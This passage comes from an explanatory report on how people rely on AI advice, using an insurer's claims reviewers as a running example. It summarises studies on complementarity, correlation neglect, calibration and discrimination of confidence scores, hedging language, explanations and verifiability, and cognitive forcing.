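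The last column also shows how augmentation and complementarity can move in opposite directions. As the pair's total rises, the reviewer's gain over working alone grows from 76 claims to about 154, but the pair goes from 26 claims ahead of the system to 18 behind, and then to about 36 behind. An insurer that compared the pair's results only with the reviewer's unaided record would see steady progress and miss that the pair had fallen behind the system.

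Reviewers may change their habits. If a reviewer overturned only 1% of the right answers from the system that gets 950 right, and still corrected 40% of its wrong ones, the total would be about 960. The system's remaining errors might also be easier or harder to spot.

The count also gives every error equal weight, which matters if the reviewer catches the most harmful ones, such as refusals of urgent treatment. With the 950 system, the reviewer corrects 20 errors and introduces 38. If three of the 20 were such refusals, each again doing a hundred times the harm of an ordinary error, the reviewer would prevent as much harm as 317 ordinary errors and cause as much as 38.

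Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the rule for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that when the person and the AI agree, the person keeps that answer. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, the pair does better than either alone exactly when the person's rescues outnumber their wrongful overrides. If the person is more accurate, the AI's advice must correct the person more often than it misleads them. The proof applies to any reviewer because it doesn't depend on how people think, but it doesn't show how to produce more rescues.

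Complementarity can also take more effort than it is worth. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual definition ignores both the size of the gain and the effort behind it. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 claims to raise the number of correct decisions from 850 to 876, each additional correct decision takes more than six hours. The definition is also relative, so a pair that scores 62% achieves complementarity if its members score 55% and 60% alone. Nobody can calculate complementarity until the right answers are known, so it can't help a reviewer who is still deciding a claim.

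### Why shared evidence matters

A reviewer can correct a wrong answer only by knowing or noticing something that the system missed. Suppose the system gets 150 claims wrong, and the reviewer alone would also get 60 of those wrong. That leaves 90 that the reviewer could correct, so the pair can get at most 940 right unless the reviewer rejects an answer they both reached. If the reviewer would get all 150 wrong, there would be none to correct. The pair therefore benefits when the reviewer and the system make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes the success of mixed groups of doctors and AI models to such differences.

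Shared evidence can also mislead the reviewer about how strong the case is. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be good or bad before review. An invoice dated before the accident triples the odds that it is bad, and the reviewer's call to a witness multiplies the odds that it is good by five. If these clues are independent, the odds are 5 to 3 in favour of paying.

The system recommends refusal with odds of 3 to 1, based only on the invoice. A reviewer who treats this recommendation as new evidence counts the invoice twice and arrives at odds of 9 to 5 in favour of refusing. The advice contains no new information, but it changes the decision for the worse. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

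Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. They measure evidence by the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces simply add up. A person who completely neglects the overlap decides by this rule:

combined evidence = own evidence + trust × the AI's evidence

Trust here means the weight that the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 is full weight. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A weak AI makes the person less accurate than they would be alone when overlap is greater than 1 − trust/2. At full trust, this threshold is one half.

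In this region, a more capable AI can do more harm. For example, a reviewer might be right 80% of the time, trust the AI fully and already have 90% of the AI's evidence. According to the model's formulas, an AI that performs at chance leaves the reviewer's accuracy at 80%, because its evidence is too weak to affect decisions. An AI that is right 67% of the time lowers the reviewer's accuracy to 79%, because the reviewer now counts more evidence twice. The new information makes up for the double counting only when the AI is right about 77% of the time.

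The loss in this example is small, and in the model an AI more accurate than the person never leaves them worse off than they were alone. The insurer's system, at 85%, meets that condition. But double counting can still stop the reviewer and system together from beating the system alone. By the same formulas, a reviewer who fully trusts the 85% system and neglects the overlap does better than the system alone only if they already have less than about 55% of its evidence. An insurer may therefore gain more from a system that detects what reviewers miss than from one that is slightly more accurate about what they already see.

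Lower trust can be useful in this model because it limits the damage from double counting, but it also wastes good advice. Wasted advice was the larger problem when Kong and colleagues analysed real data from ChatBench, in which online workers answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers already had only an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama-3.1-8b's, and the data ruled out the possibility that they completely ignored this overlap. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate the harm that the theory predicts.

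Instead, the workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With GPT-4o they scored 85.1%, while the model alone scored 88.4%. When they disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that used the worker's confidence and the model's record on each question adopted it 92% of the time and scored 87.7%. With the weaker Llama model, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do. It therefore makes sense to aim for more trust only where the AI is strong.

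### How to measure appropriate reliance

Accuracy shows whether the pair succeeded, but not why. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. About half of the 22 studies in the review use them. Both measures require the person to make a judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
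- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

The reviewer who got 876 claims right kept their own answer on 60 of the 90 claims where only they were right, so their self-reliance is 67%. Since the reviewer and the system share 60 errors, only the system is right on 140 claims. The reviewer switched to the system's answer on 106 of these and overrode it on the other 34, so their AI reliance is 76%.

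A different reviewer, shown in the earlier table of four outcomes, caught 85 of the system's errors but changed 85 of its right answers to wrong ones. On the same assumptions, that reviewer's self-reliance is 94%, but their AI reliance is 39%. They need help recognising their own errors, and warnings about the system's errors would do little for them.

Doctors show a similar pattern. Campagner and colleagues collected results from seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI. The last two columns below come from their counts of each outcome.

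| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Switched when only the AI was right | Held firm when only the doctor was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
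| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Doctors with AI did better than either alone in the last three studies, where the doctors were more accurate than the AI, but not in any of the other four. Campagner and colleagues call these failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's efforts to correct it.

Their own counts suggest that people listened to the AI too little, not that it dominated them. In the knee study, doctors gave up a right answer for wrong advice 21 times, but kept a wrong answer against right advice 238 times. In all four failures, people kept a right answer against wrong advice at least 85% of the time.

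In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, by contrast, people readily accepted wrong answers to the film questions. One likely reason for the difference is that the doctors were experts who had already committed to a diagnosis, while many people answering the film questions had no idea what colour the turtle was.

Interpreting the measures also requires knowing the number of cases behind them. Doctors switched at the same low rate, 34%, in the colitis and small-bowel studies, but only the colitis study showed complementarity. In that study, doctors were right not to switch 494 times and wrong not to switch 345 times. In the small-bowel study, they were right not to switch 336 times and wrong 350 times.

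Simpler measures don't show these differences. An agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. The reviewer with 85 rescues and 85 wrongful overrides agreed with the system on 830 claims and got 850 right. A reviewer who overrode all 150 errors and only 20 right answers would also agree on 830 claims, but would get 980 right. One who overrode 170 right answers and no errors would have the same agreement rate and get only 680 right. The switching rate, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, has the same weakness because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike.

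Trust questionnaires measure the decision even less directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that people can report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. A reviewer who shares many of the system's errors would often agree with it and so might report high trust, but we could learn nothing from that rating about the few claims on which the two differ.

The two standard measures have a practical drawback, since the reviewer must decide each test claim twice. Writing down a first answer may also make people more attached to it, so the results may understate how often they follow the system in ordinary work, where the advice is on the screen from the start. Even with 1,000 claims, the reviewer's self-reliance of 67% is based on only 90 cases, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 76%.

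## Does it help to show how confident the system is?

An insurer might print a confidence score beside each recommendation, such as "refuse, 90%", to help its reviewer tell good advice from bad. The score is the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. How useful the scores are depends partly on whether they are accurate on average and partly on whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

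### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are well calibrated if answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, answers marked 70% are right 70% of the time, and so on. Nobody can check a single score this way, because one answer is simply right or wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error, therefore sorts answers into groups with similar scores and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × size of the gap between its accuracy and its average score)

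Suppose the claims system, which gets 850 of 1,000 claims right, gives three different scores.

| Score shown | Claims | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 470 | 94% | 4 points | 2.0 |
| 90% | 300 | 246 | 82% | 8 points | 2.4 |
| 80% | 200 | 134 | 67% | 13 points | 2.6 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | | 7.0 |

The expected calibration error is 7 points, and the system is overconfident in every group. An engineer could fix this without changing the system, by displaying 94%, 82% and 67% instead. The calibration error on these claims would then be zero.

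A system that marks every claim 85% and gets 85% of them right would also have a calibration error of zero. But its scores wouldn't help the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if the scores are uninformative and 1 if they separate right from wrong perfectly.

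The AUC in the table stays at 0.71 after the engineer corrects the scores, because the correction does not change the order of the groups. A system can also have poor calibration but a perfect AUC. If it marked all its right answers 60% and all its wrong ones 59%, its calibration error would be 43 points, but a reviewer who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, calculate how much discrimination helps someone who uses the scores perfectly. The best rule is to follow the system only when its chance of being right, given the score, is higher than the person's own. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time should follow the system on the first two groups and decide the last 200 claims alone. That gives 470 + 246 + 160, or 876 correct decisions. If every claim were marked 85%, the reviewer should always follow the system and would get 850 right.

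Calibration still matters for this rule. The uncorrected scores put the last group at 80%, which matches the reviewer's own record, so a reviewer who believed those scores would see no reason to step in.

A less accurate system can help more than a more accurate one. By Li and Steyvers's formula, a system that got only 800 claims right, but whose confidence scores had an AUC of 0.90, would bring this reviewer to about 902 correct claims. But if a person working alone would do no better than guessing, only the system's accuracy matters, because they should always follow its advice.

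Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their answer. Each person used one of five AI advisers for 100 animations.

| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser's AUC | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
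| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People whose adviser gave uninformative scores were about as accurate as the adviser, while those who saw the most informative scores were 12 points more accurate than theirs. The adviser with the most informative scores was no more accurate than people were on their own, yet it helped them more than three of the four more accurate advisers did. However, participants learned the correct answer after every animation, so they had many chances to find out how informative the scores were.

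### What people do with the scores

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found, in an experiment with 72 people, that people appropriately trusted the model more when it displayed higher confidence, but that showing confidence did not make the person and AI more accurate together. The people and the model tended to be unsure about the same cases, so when a low score correctly indicated that the model might be wrong, people had no better answer.

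The dot experiment largely avoided this problem. Its advisers were simulated, and every animation had the same numbers of dots, so a low score did not mark a harder case. Real systems often make mistakes on blurred photographs and vague forms, which are difficult for people too. The gains in the dot experiment are therefore probably larger than an insurer should expect.

Confidence scores that are too high or too low on average also affect how often people take an AI's advice, and most do not notice the error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was always 70% accurate. Its scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, and people adopted its advice 40%, 57% and 70% of the time respectively. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points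 with the calibrated AI, compared with 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI recognised what was wrong with its scores.

In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and got feedback on their practice cases. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but their results did not improve. They followed the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also lost trust in its answers and rejected more of its good advice. The AI was exactly as accurate as before, but people can easily take a warning that a system overstates its confidence to mean that the system is bad.

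People gain less from an AI's help when its confidence is misleading on a particular case. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each of the AI's answers came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

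The helpful pattern, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibration", is closer to discrimination because it depends on whether the label separates right answers from wrong ones. Their comparison also uses different puzzles for each pattern, always in the same order, so some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles.

The experiment does show that labelling answers "low confidence" by default is risky. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, on a scale where values above 1 mean that keeping it was more common than switching. The value was 0.54 when the labels correctly suggested whether to trust the advice and 6.29 when they suggested the opposite. A claims system that marked most of its answers "low" to be cautious would lead the reviewer to reject a lot of good advice.

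Some evidence supports deliberately exaggerating confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who found that people sometimes decide better when an AI appears more confident than it is. This is plausible where people give good advice too little weight, as the online workers in Kong and colleagues' analysis did. But exaggerating confidence also makes wrong answers more persuasive, and a reviewer who discovered it would have good reason to stop believing the scores.

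### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can learn to read a miscalibrated score if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of dots, an AI's answer and its confidence score, and asked whether the AI was right. The colours were equally common, so the score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its scores were centred correctly, too high or too low, or they were reversed, so that low confidence meant a right answer.

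| Scores | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Confidence scores that were too high or too low did almost no lasting harm. Reversed scores caused much more difficulty. In the group that saw them, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

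The researchers describe the learning with a simple equation, again using the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds that the person gives the AI = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the displayed score

After each result, baseline trust and sensitivity both shift in proportion to how surprising the result was. In the group whose scores were too high, the estimated values imply that people read a score of 60% as about a 70% chance of being right at first, and as about a one-in-three chance by the end. They had learned to adjust every score downward while paying closer attention to the differences between scores. People who never learned the reversed pattern mostly ended up ignoring the scores.

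This learning needed a lot of feedback. Participants found out immediately after every trial whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent each time they had. The AI made about 25 errors in 50 trials, and its scores were so informative that a perfect observer could have been right 97% of the time. The claims reviewer would see only seven or eight errors in 50 claims and would get late, one-sided feedback. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

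Participants in the dot task also had only the score to guide them. In the city experiment, people who learned that the scores were misleading could use their own guesses instead, and many did so too often. Correcting the scores is therefore safer for the insurer than relying on its reviewers to do it in their heads, especially since an update may change the pattern.

### Confidence in words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually answer in sentences without a confidence score. Developers can still get one, for example from the probability that the model assigned to its answer or by asking the model to state one, but readers mostly see the wording.

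*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal probability that they were right. In the experiments, 301 people read a model's explanations of its answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the internal probability. When the explanations used the model's ordinary wording, participants tended to overestimate its accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the internal probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

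The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths, with opening words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that their ordinary wording left out. The size of the overestimate may differ in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, which left the models only 50% to 63% accurate, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old.

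Matching words to probabilities is hard because similar phrases can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
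| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 percentage points, although few writers would choose carefully between them. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the figures are rough. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. Readers take "I'm not sure" almost as an instruction to ignore the answer, which would be far too strong a warning for an answer that is 67% likely to be right.

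Whether the system expresses doubt in the first person may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions, and everyone could consult other sources. Some saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems") on half of the answers, and others saw impersonal ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems"). First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. The effects of impersonal hedges were weaker and not statistically significant, though this alone does not prove that the two kinds differ.

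Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still helped, probably because general caution is useful when half of the answers are wrong. With the claims system, randomly hedging 500 of the 1,000 answers would cast doubt on about 425 right answers and 75 wrong ones, and could easily do more harm than good. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance based on this study, recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

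A developer also cannot assume that a model's own statements of confidence are accurate. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which four language models, like the human participants, tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and predicting football results. An insurer should check phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" the same way as percentages, by counting how often answers that begin with them are right.

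### Marking the whole answer or its parts

A long answer can be right about the policy and wrong about the date of the accident, so a single confidence score for the whole answer may hide the part that needs checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more detailed displays of uncertainty with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which an AI answered correctly. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

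More detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. Those who saw scores for each step agreed about as often as those who saw no uncertainty but checked less, clicking on the AI's sources for 32% of questions instead of 56% and searching the web for 25% instead of 34%. Scores for steps and for whole answers both made people less confident in their own final answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

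A diagram of the reasoning could give the impression that somebody has already done the checking. A reviewer handling an insurance claim, for example, might see a row of steps marked 95% and not open the garage's invoice. Shaded words have a different weakness, because the shading shows how predictable each word was to the model rather than whether the statement is true. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

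The experiment does not isolate the effect of detail, because each display also used a different picture, and the shaded words used a different method of estimating uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues also did not correct the scores, and they suggest that overconfident scores may be one reason accuracy did not improve. Better scores might help, but until someone shows that they do, an insurer has no good reason to prefer a detailed display to a single score, and should check whether reviewers still open the documents.

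### When a score is worth showing

A confidence score can help when wrong answers get clearly lower scores than right ones, and when the reviewer does better than the system on the low-scoring claims. The insurer can test both conditions by counting the system's right answers at each score and having the reviewer judge the same claims without seeing the system's answers.

A confidence score will mislead if it is accurate only on average. In the earlier example, the system's refusals were right 60% of the time and its payments 93%. A score of 85% on every claim would match the system's overall accuracy but be 25 points too high for refusals and 8 points too low for payments. The insurer should check calibration separately for each kind of recommendation.

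A confidence score adds nothing if the reviewer is unsure about the same claims as the system, even when the score is well calibrated and separates the system's correct answers from its wrong ones. The two reviewers below each get 800 claims right when working alone.

| Corrected score | Claims | System right | First reviewer right | Second reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 500 | 470 | 400 | 450 |
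| 82% | 300 | 246 | 240 | 225 |
| 67% | 200 | 134 | 160 | 125 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 800 | 800 |

The first reviewer should take over the 200 low-scoring claims, which brings the total to 876. The second reviewer is less accurate than the system at every score, so the score alone is never a reason to override the system. Following the system throughout gives a total of 850. This reviewer may still catch individual mistakes by reading the file, but the score does not help find them. About 200 blind judgments on low-scoring claims would be enough to tell the two reviewers apart. For the second reviewer, a low score is useful only as a signal to get information the system did not have, for example by calling the garage or asking a colleague who knows more about burst pipes.

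## How can an interface help a person catch a wrong answer?

A call to the garage may show that the system is wrong about a claim, but it takes time, and on most claims it will only confirm the system's answer. A check pays if its value, averaged over many claims, is greater than the time it takes:

value of a check = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × loss avoided

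Suppose the system is wrong on 15% of claims, a check catches 60% of those errors, and each missed error takes 40 minutes to fix. A check then saves an average of 0.15 × 0.6 × 40 = 3.6 minutes per claim, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes ten. If a new version is wrong on only 5% of claims, a check saves an average of 1.2 minutes, so even a two-minute check takes more time than it saves.

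These are averages, and the value of a check varies widely between claims. In the earlier example, 40% of the system's refusals were wrong and about 7% of its payments were, so a check is worth 9.6 minutes on a refusal and 1.6 minutes on a payment. The value also depends on how much harm an error would do. If we again count the ten wrongful refusals of urgent treatment at a hundred times the usual harm, the average value of a check rises from 3.6 minutes to about 27, and nearly all of that comes from those ten claims.

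The formula leaves out wrongful overrides. If checking leads the reviewer to overturn 4% of the system's right answers, the loss is 0.85 × 0.04 × 40, or about 1.4 minutes per claim, which leaves a net value of 2.2 minutes. With the better version, the loss (1.5 minutes) exceeds the gain (1.2 minutes), so the check would do harm even if it took no time.

The formula also doesn't show that the reviewer spends the time on a check, while the insurer or the claimant bears most of the loss from an error. A reviewer with a daily target may sensibly skip a check that the insurer would want. An interface can help by making the check faster or more likely to reveal an error, for example by opening the policy at the relevant clause with the invoice beside it.

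### When an explanation saves work

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh effort against benefit in this way. In five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the exit it suggested, and others also saw its route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error without solving the maze.

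| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Highlighted the route in a small maze (10 × 10 squares) | No clear change |
| Highlighted the route in a medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear change |
| Highlighted the route in a large maze (50 × 50) | Less often |
| Wrote the route out in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, in medium and large mazes | More often than with highlighting |
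| Coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, in a large maze | Never |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer, in a large maze | Less often |

Explaining the AI's answer by showing its route saves people a lot of effort in a large maze, but none in a small one, where tracing that route takes about as much effort as finding their own. A written version of the route contained the same information as a highlighted one, but it was so tedious to follow that people did no better with it than with no explanation.

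The last experiment measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer with an explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't. They suggested afterwards that those mazes were not hard enough. That may be right, but a designer still can't use the theory to predict how much work an explanation has to save before it helps.

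The result for the blue route is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from 15 people and because software that can detect where a route crosses a wall could reject the route itself. If a claims system can detect that an invoice is older than the accident, the insurer should have it report the problem instead of relying on the reviewer to notice a colour. Explanations matter most for errors that software cannot detect but a person can recognise quickly.

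### The dispute over explanations

Few explanations let a person check an answer as easily as a route drawn through a maze does. A more common kind lists the inputs that most influenced the answer, such as the size of an insurance claim and the age of the policy, or highlights the most influential words in a document. Designers hoped that people would notice when the reasoning made no sense and reject the answer.

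In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested AI help with and without explanations on 1,626 people. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the reasoning questions.

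On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were 89% accurate, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the answer were 88% accurate. In none of the three tasks did adding an explanation clearly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone. For beer reviews and reasoning questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases.

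Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved people's accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5%. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could see those mistakes easily and so learned to rely on the AI less. Participants in all three tasks found out after every question whether they were right, feedback that few claims reviewers get.

Several earlier experiments reported gains from explanations, but the AI in them was much more accurate than the people. In one, people detected fake reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with help from an AI that detected them 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree more often with such an AI will raise their score, whether or not they understand the explanation. These gains, though real, don't show that explanations help people catch errors.

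The reasoning questions show why an argument can mislead. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every wrong option, in the same style as the arguments for the right ones. Suppose a claims system is right 85% of the time and can give a convincing reason for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing reason then raises the chance that an answer is right only to 86%. Checking the invoice is more useful if it supports 90% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right then rises to 96% if the invoice supports it and falls to 41% if it doesn't.

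*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a general theory that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Some problems, such as mazes, are slow to solve but quick to check once somebody proposes a solution. On this view, it hardly matters whether an explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. An accurate description might help an engineer fix the system but do little to help a reviewer check the answer.

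Fok and Weld, who also worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the person or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone.

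The split looks almost too neat, and Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were public. They acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree, so placing each study takes some judgment. In two of the five successes, people could also interact with the AI about its answers. Interaction alone cannot be enough, since Jones and colleagues found that a wrong assistant persuaded more people in conversation than with a one-line hint. The theory still explains the maze results and the failures in Bansal and colleagues' experiment better than the idea that explanations are generally good or bad.

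A check can also show that an explanation is wrong without showing whether the answer is wrong. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. If the system recommends paying a claim because of a receipt that turns out to be for another car, the reviewer knows that the reason fails, but the claim may still be valid.

### Reasons, evidence, counter-arguments and limits

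"Explanation" covers several kinds of help that a reviewer would use differently. The table gives examples for a flood claim that the system recommends refusing.

| Kind of help | What the screen shows | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The size of the claim and the age of the policy had the most influence | Judge whether the reasoning seems sensible |
| Source evidence | The clause that excludes river floods, beside the surveyor's note on where the water came from | Check whether the answer is right |
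| Counter-argument | The surveyor's note could also describe a burst pipe, which the policy covers | Investigate a particular alternative |
| Statement of limits | The system often misreads handwritten notes | Decide how carefully to check |

Source evidence comes closest to making an answer as easy to check as a route drawn through a maze. Fok and Weld give short factual questions as a good case for it. A passage from a trusted source can settle such a question by itself. Answers about insurance policies are harder to check, because a genuine quotation can leave out an exception that appears two pages later. The interface should therefore make the surrounding text easy to read, and the insurer should test whether reviewers read it.

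Counter-arguments make people less ready to agree with an AI, but do not always lead to better answers. Bansal and colleagues tried an adaptive display that always explained the AI's answer and, when the AI's confidence was low, also argued for the next most likely answer. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves and notice when a high-confidence answer was wrong.

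Telling people about a system's limits can affect how they judge its individual answers. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five introductions to their skin-image classifier. One introduction demonstrated how rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction. It was the only one that reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the classifier's actual performance. The set of 15 images that people saw had a considerably larger effect than the introduction. Participants rated predictions but didn't make diagnoses, so the study can't show whether such a warning would prevent wrong decisions.

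An interface can also show what the system detected without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the biased AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed unbiased.

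For the insurer, this would mean showing "invoice dated before the accident" instead of "refuse". But advice with less influence may also prevent fewer of the reviewer's own mistakes. An insurer should test flags both on claims the system gets right and on claims it gets wrong.

### Making people think before they accept

Evidence only helps reviewers who look at it. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid hasty conclusions.

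Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such steps in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements, and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

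One group worked without AI. Two groups saw the suggestions and explanations immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The other three groups each had a forcing step:

- They made their own decision first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
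- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Together, the forcing steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two ordinary displays, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have decided better without AI. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, finding them more difficult and liking and trusting them less. An insurer that let its reviewers vote on the interface might therefore get the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

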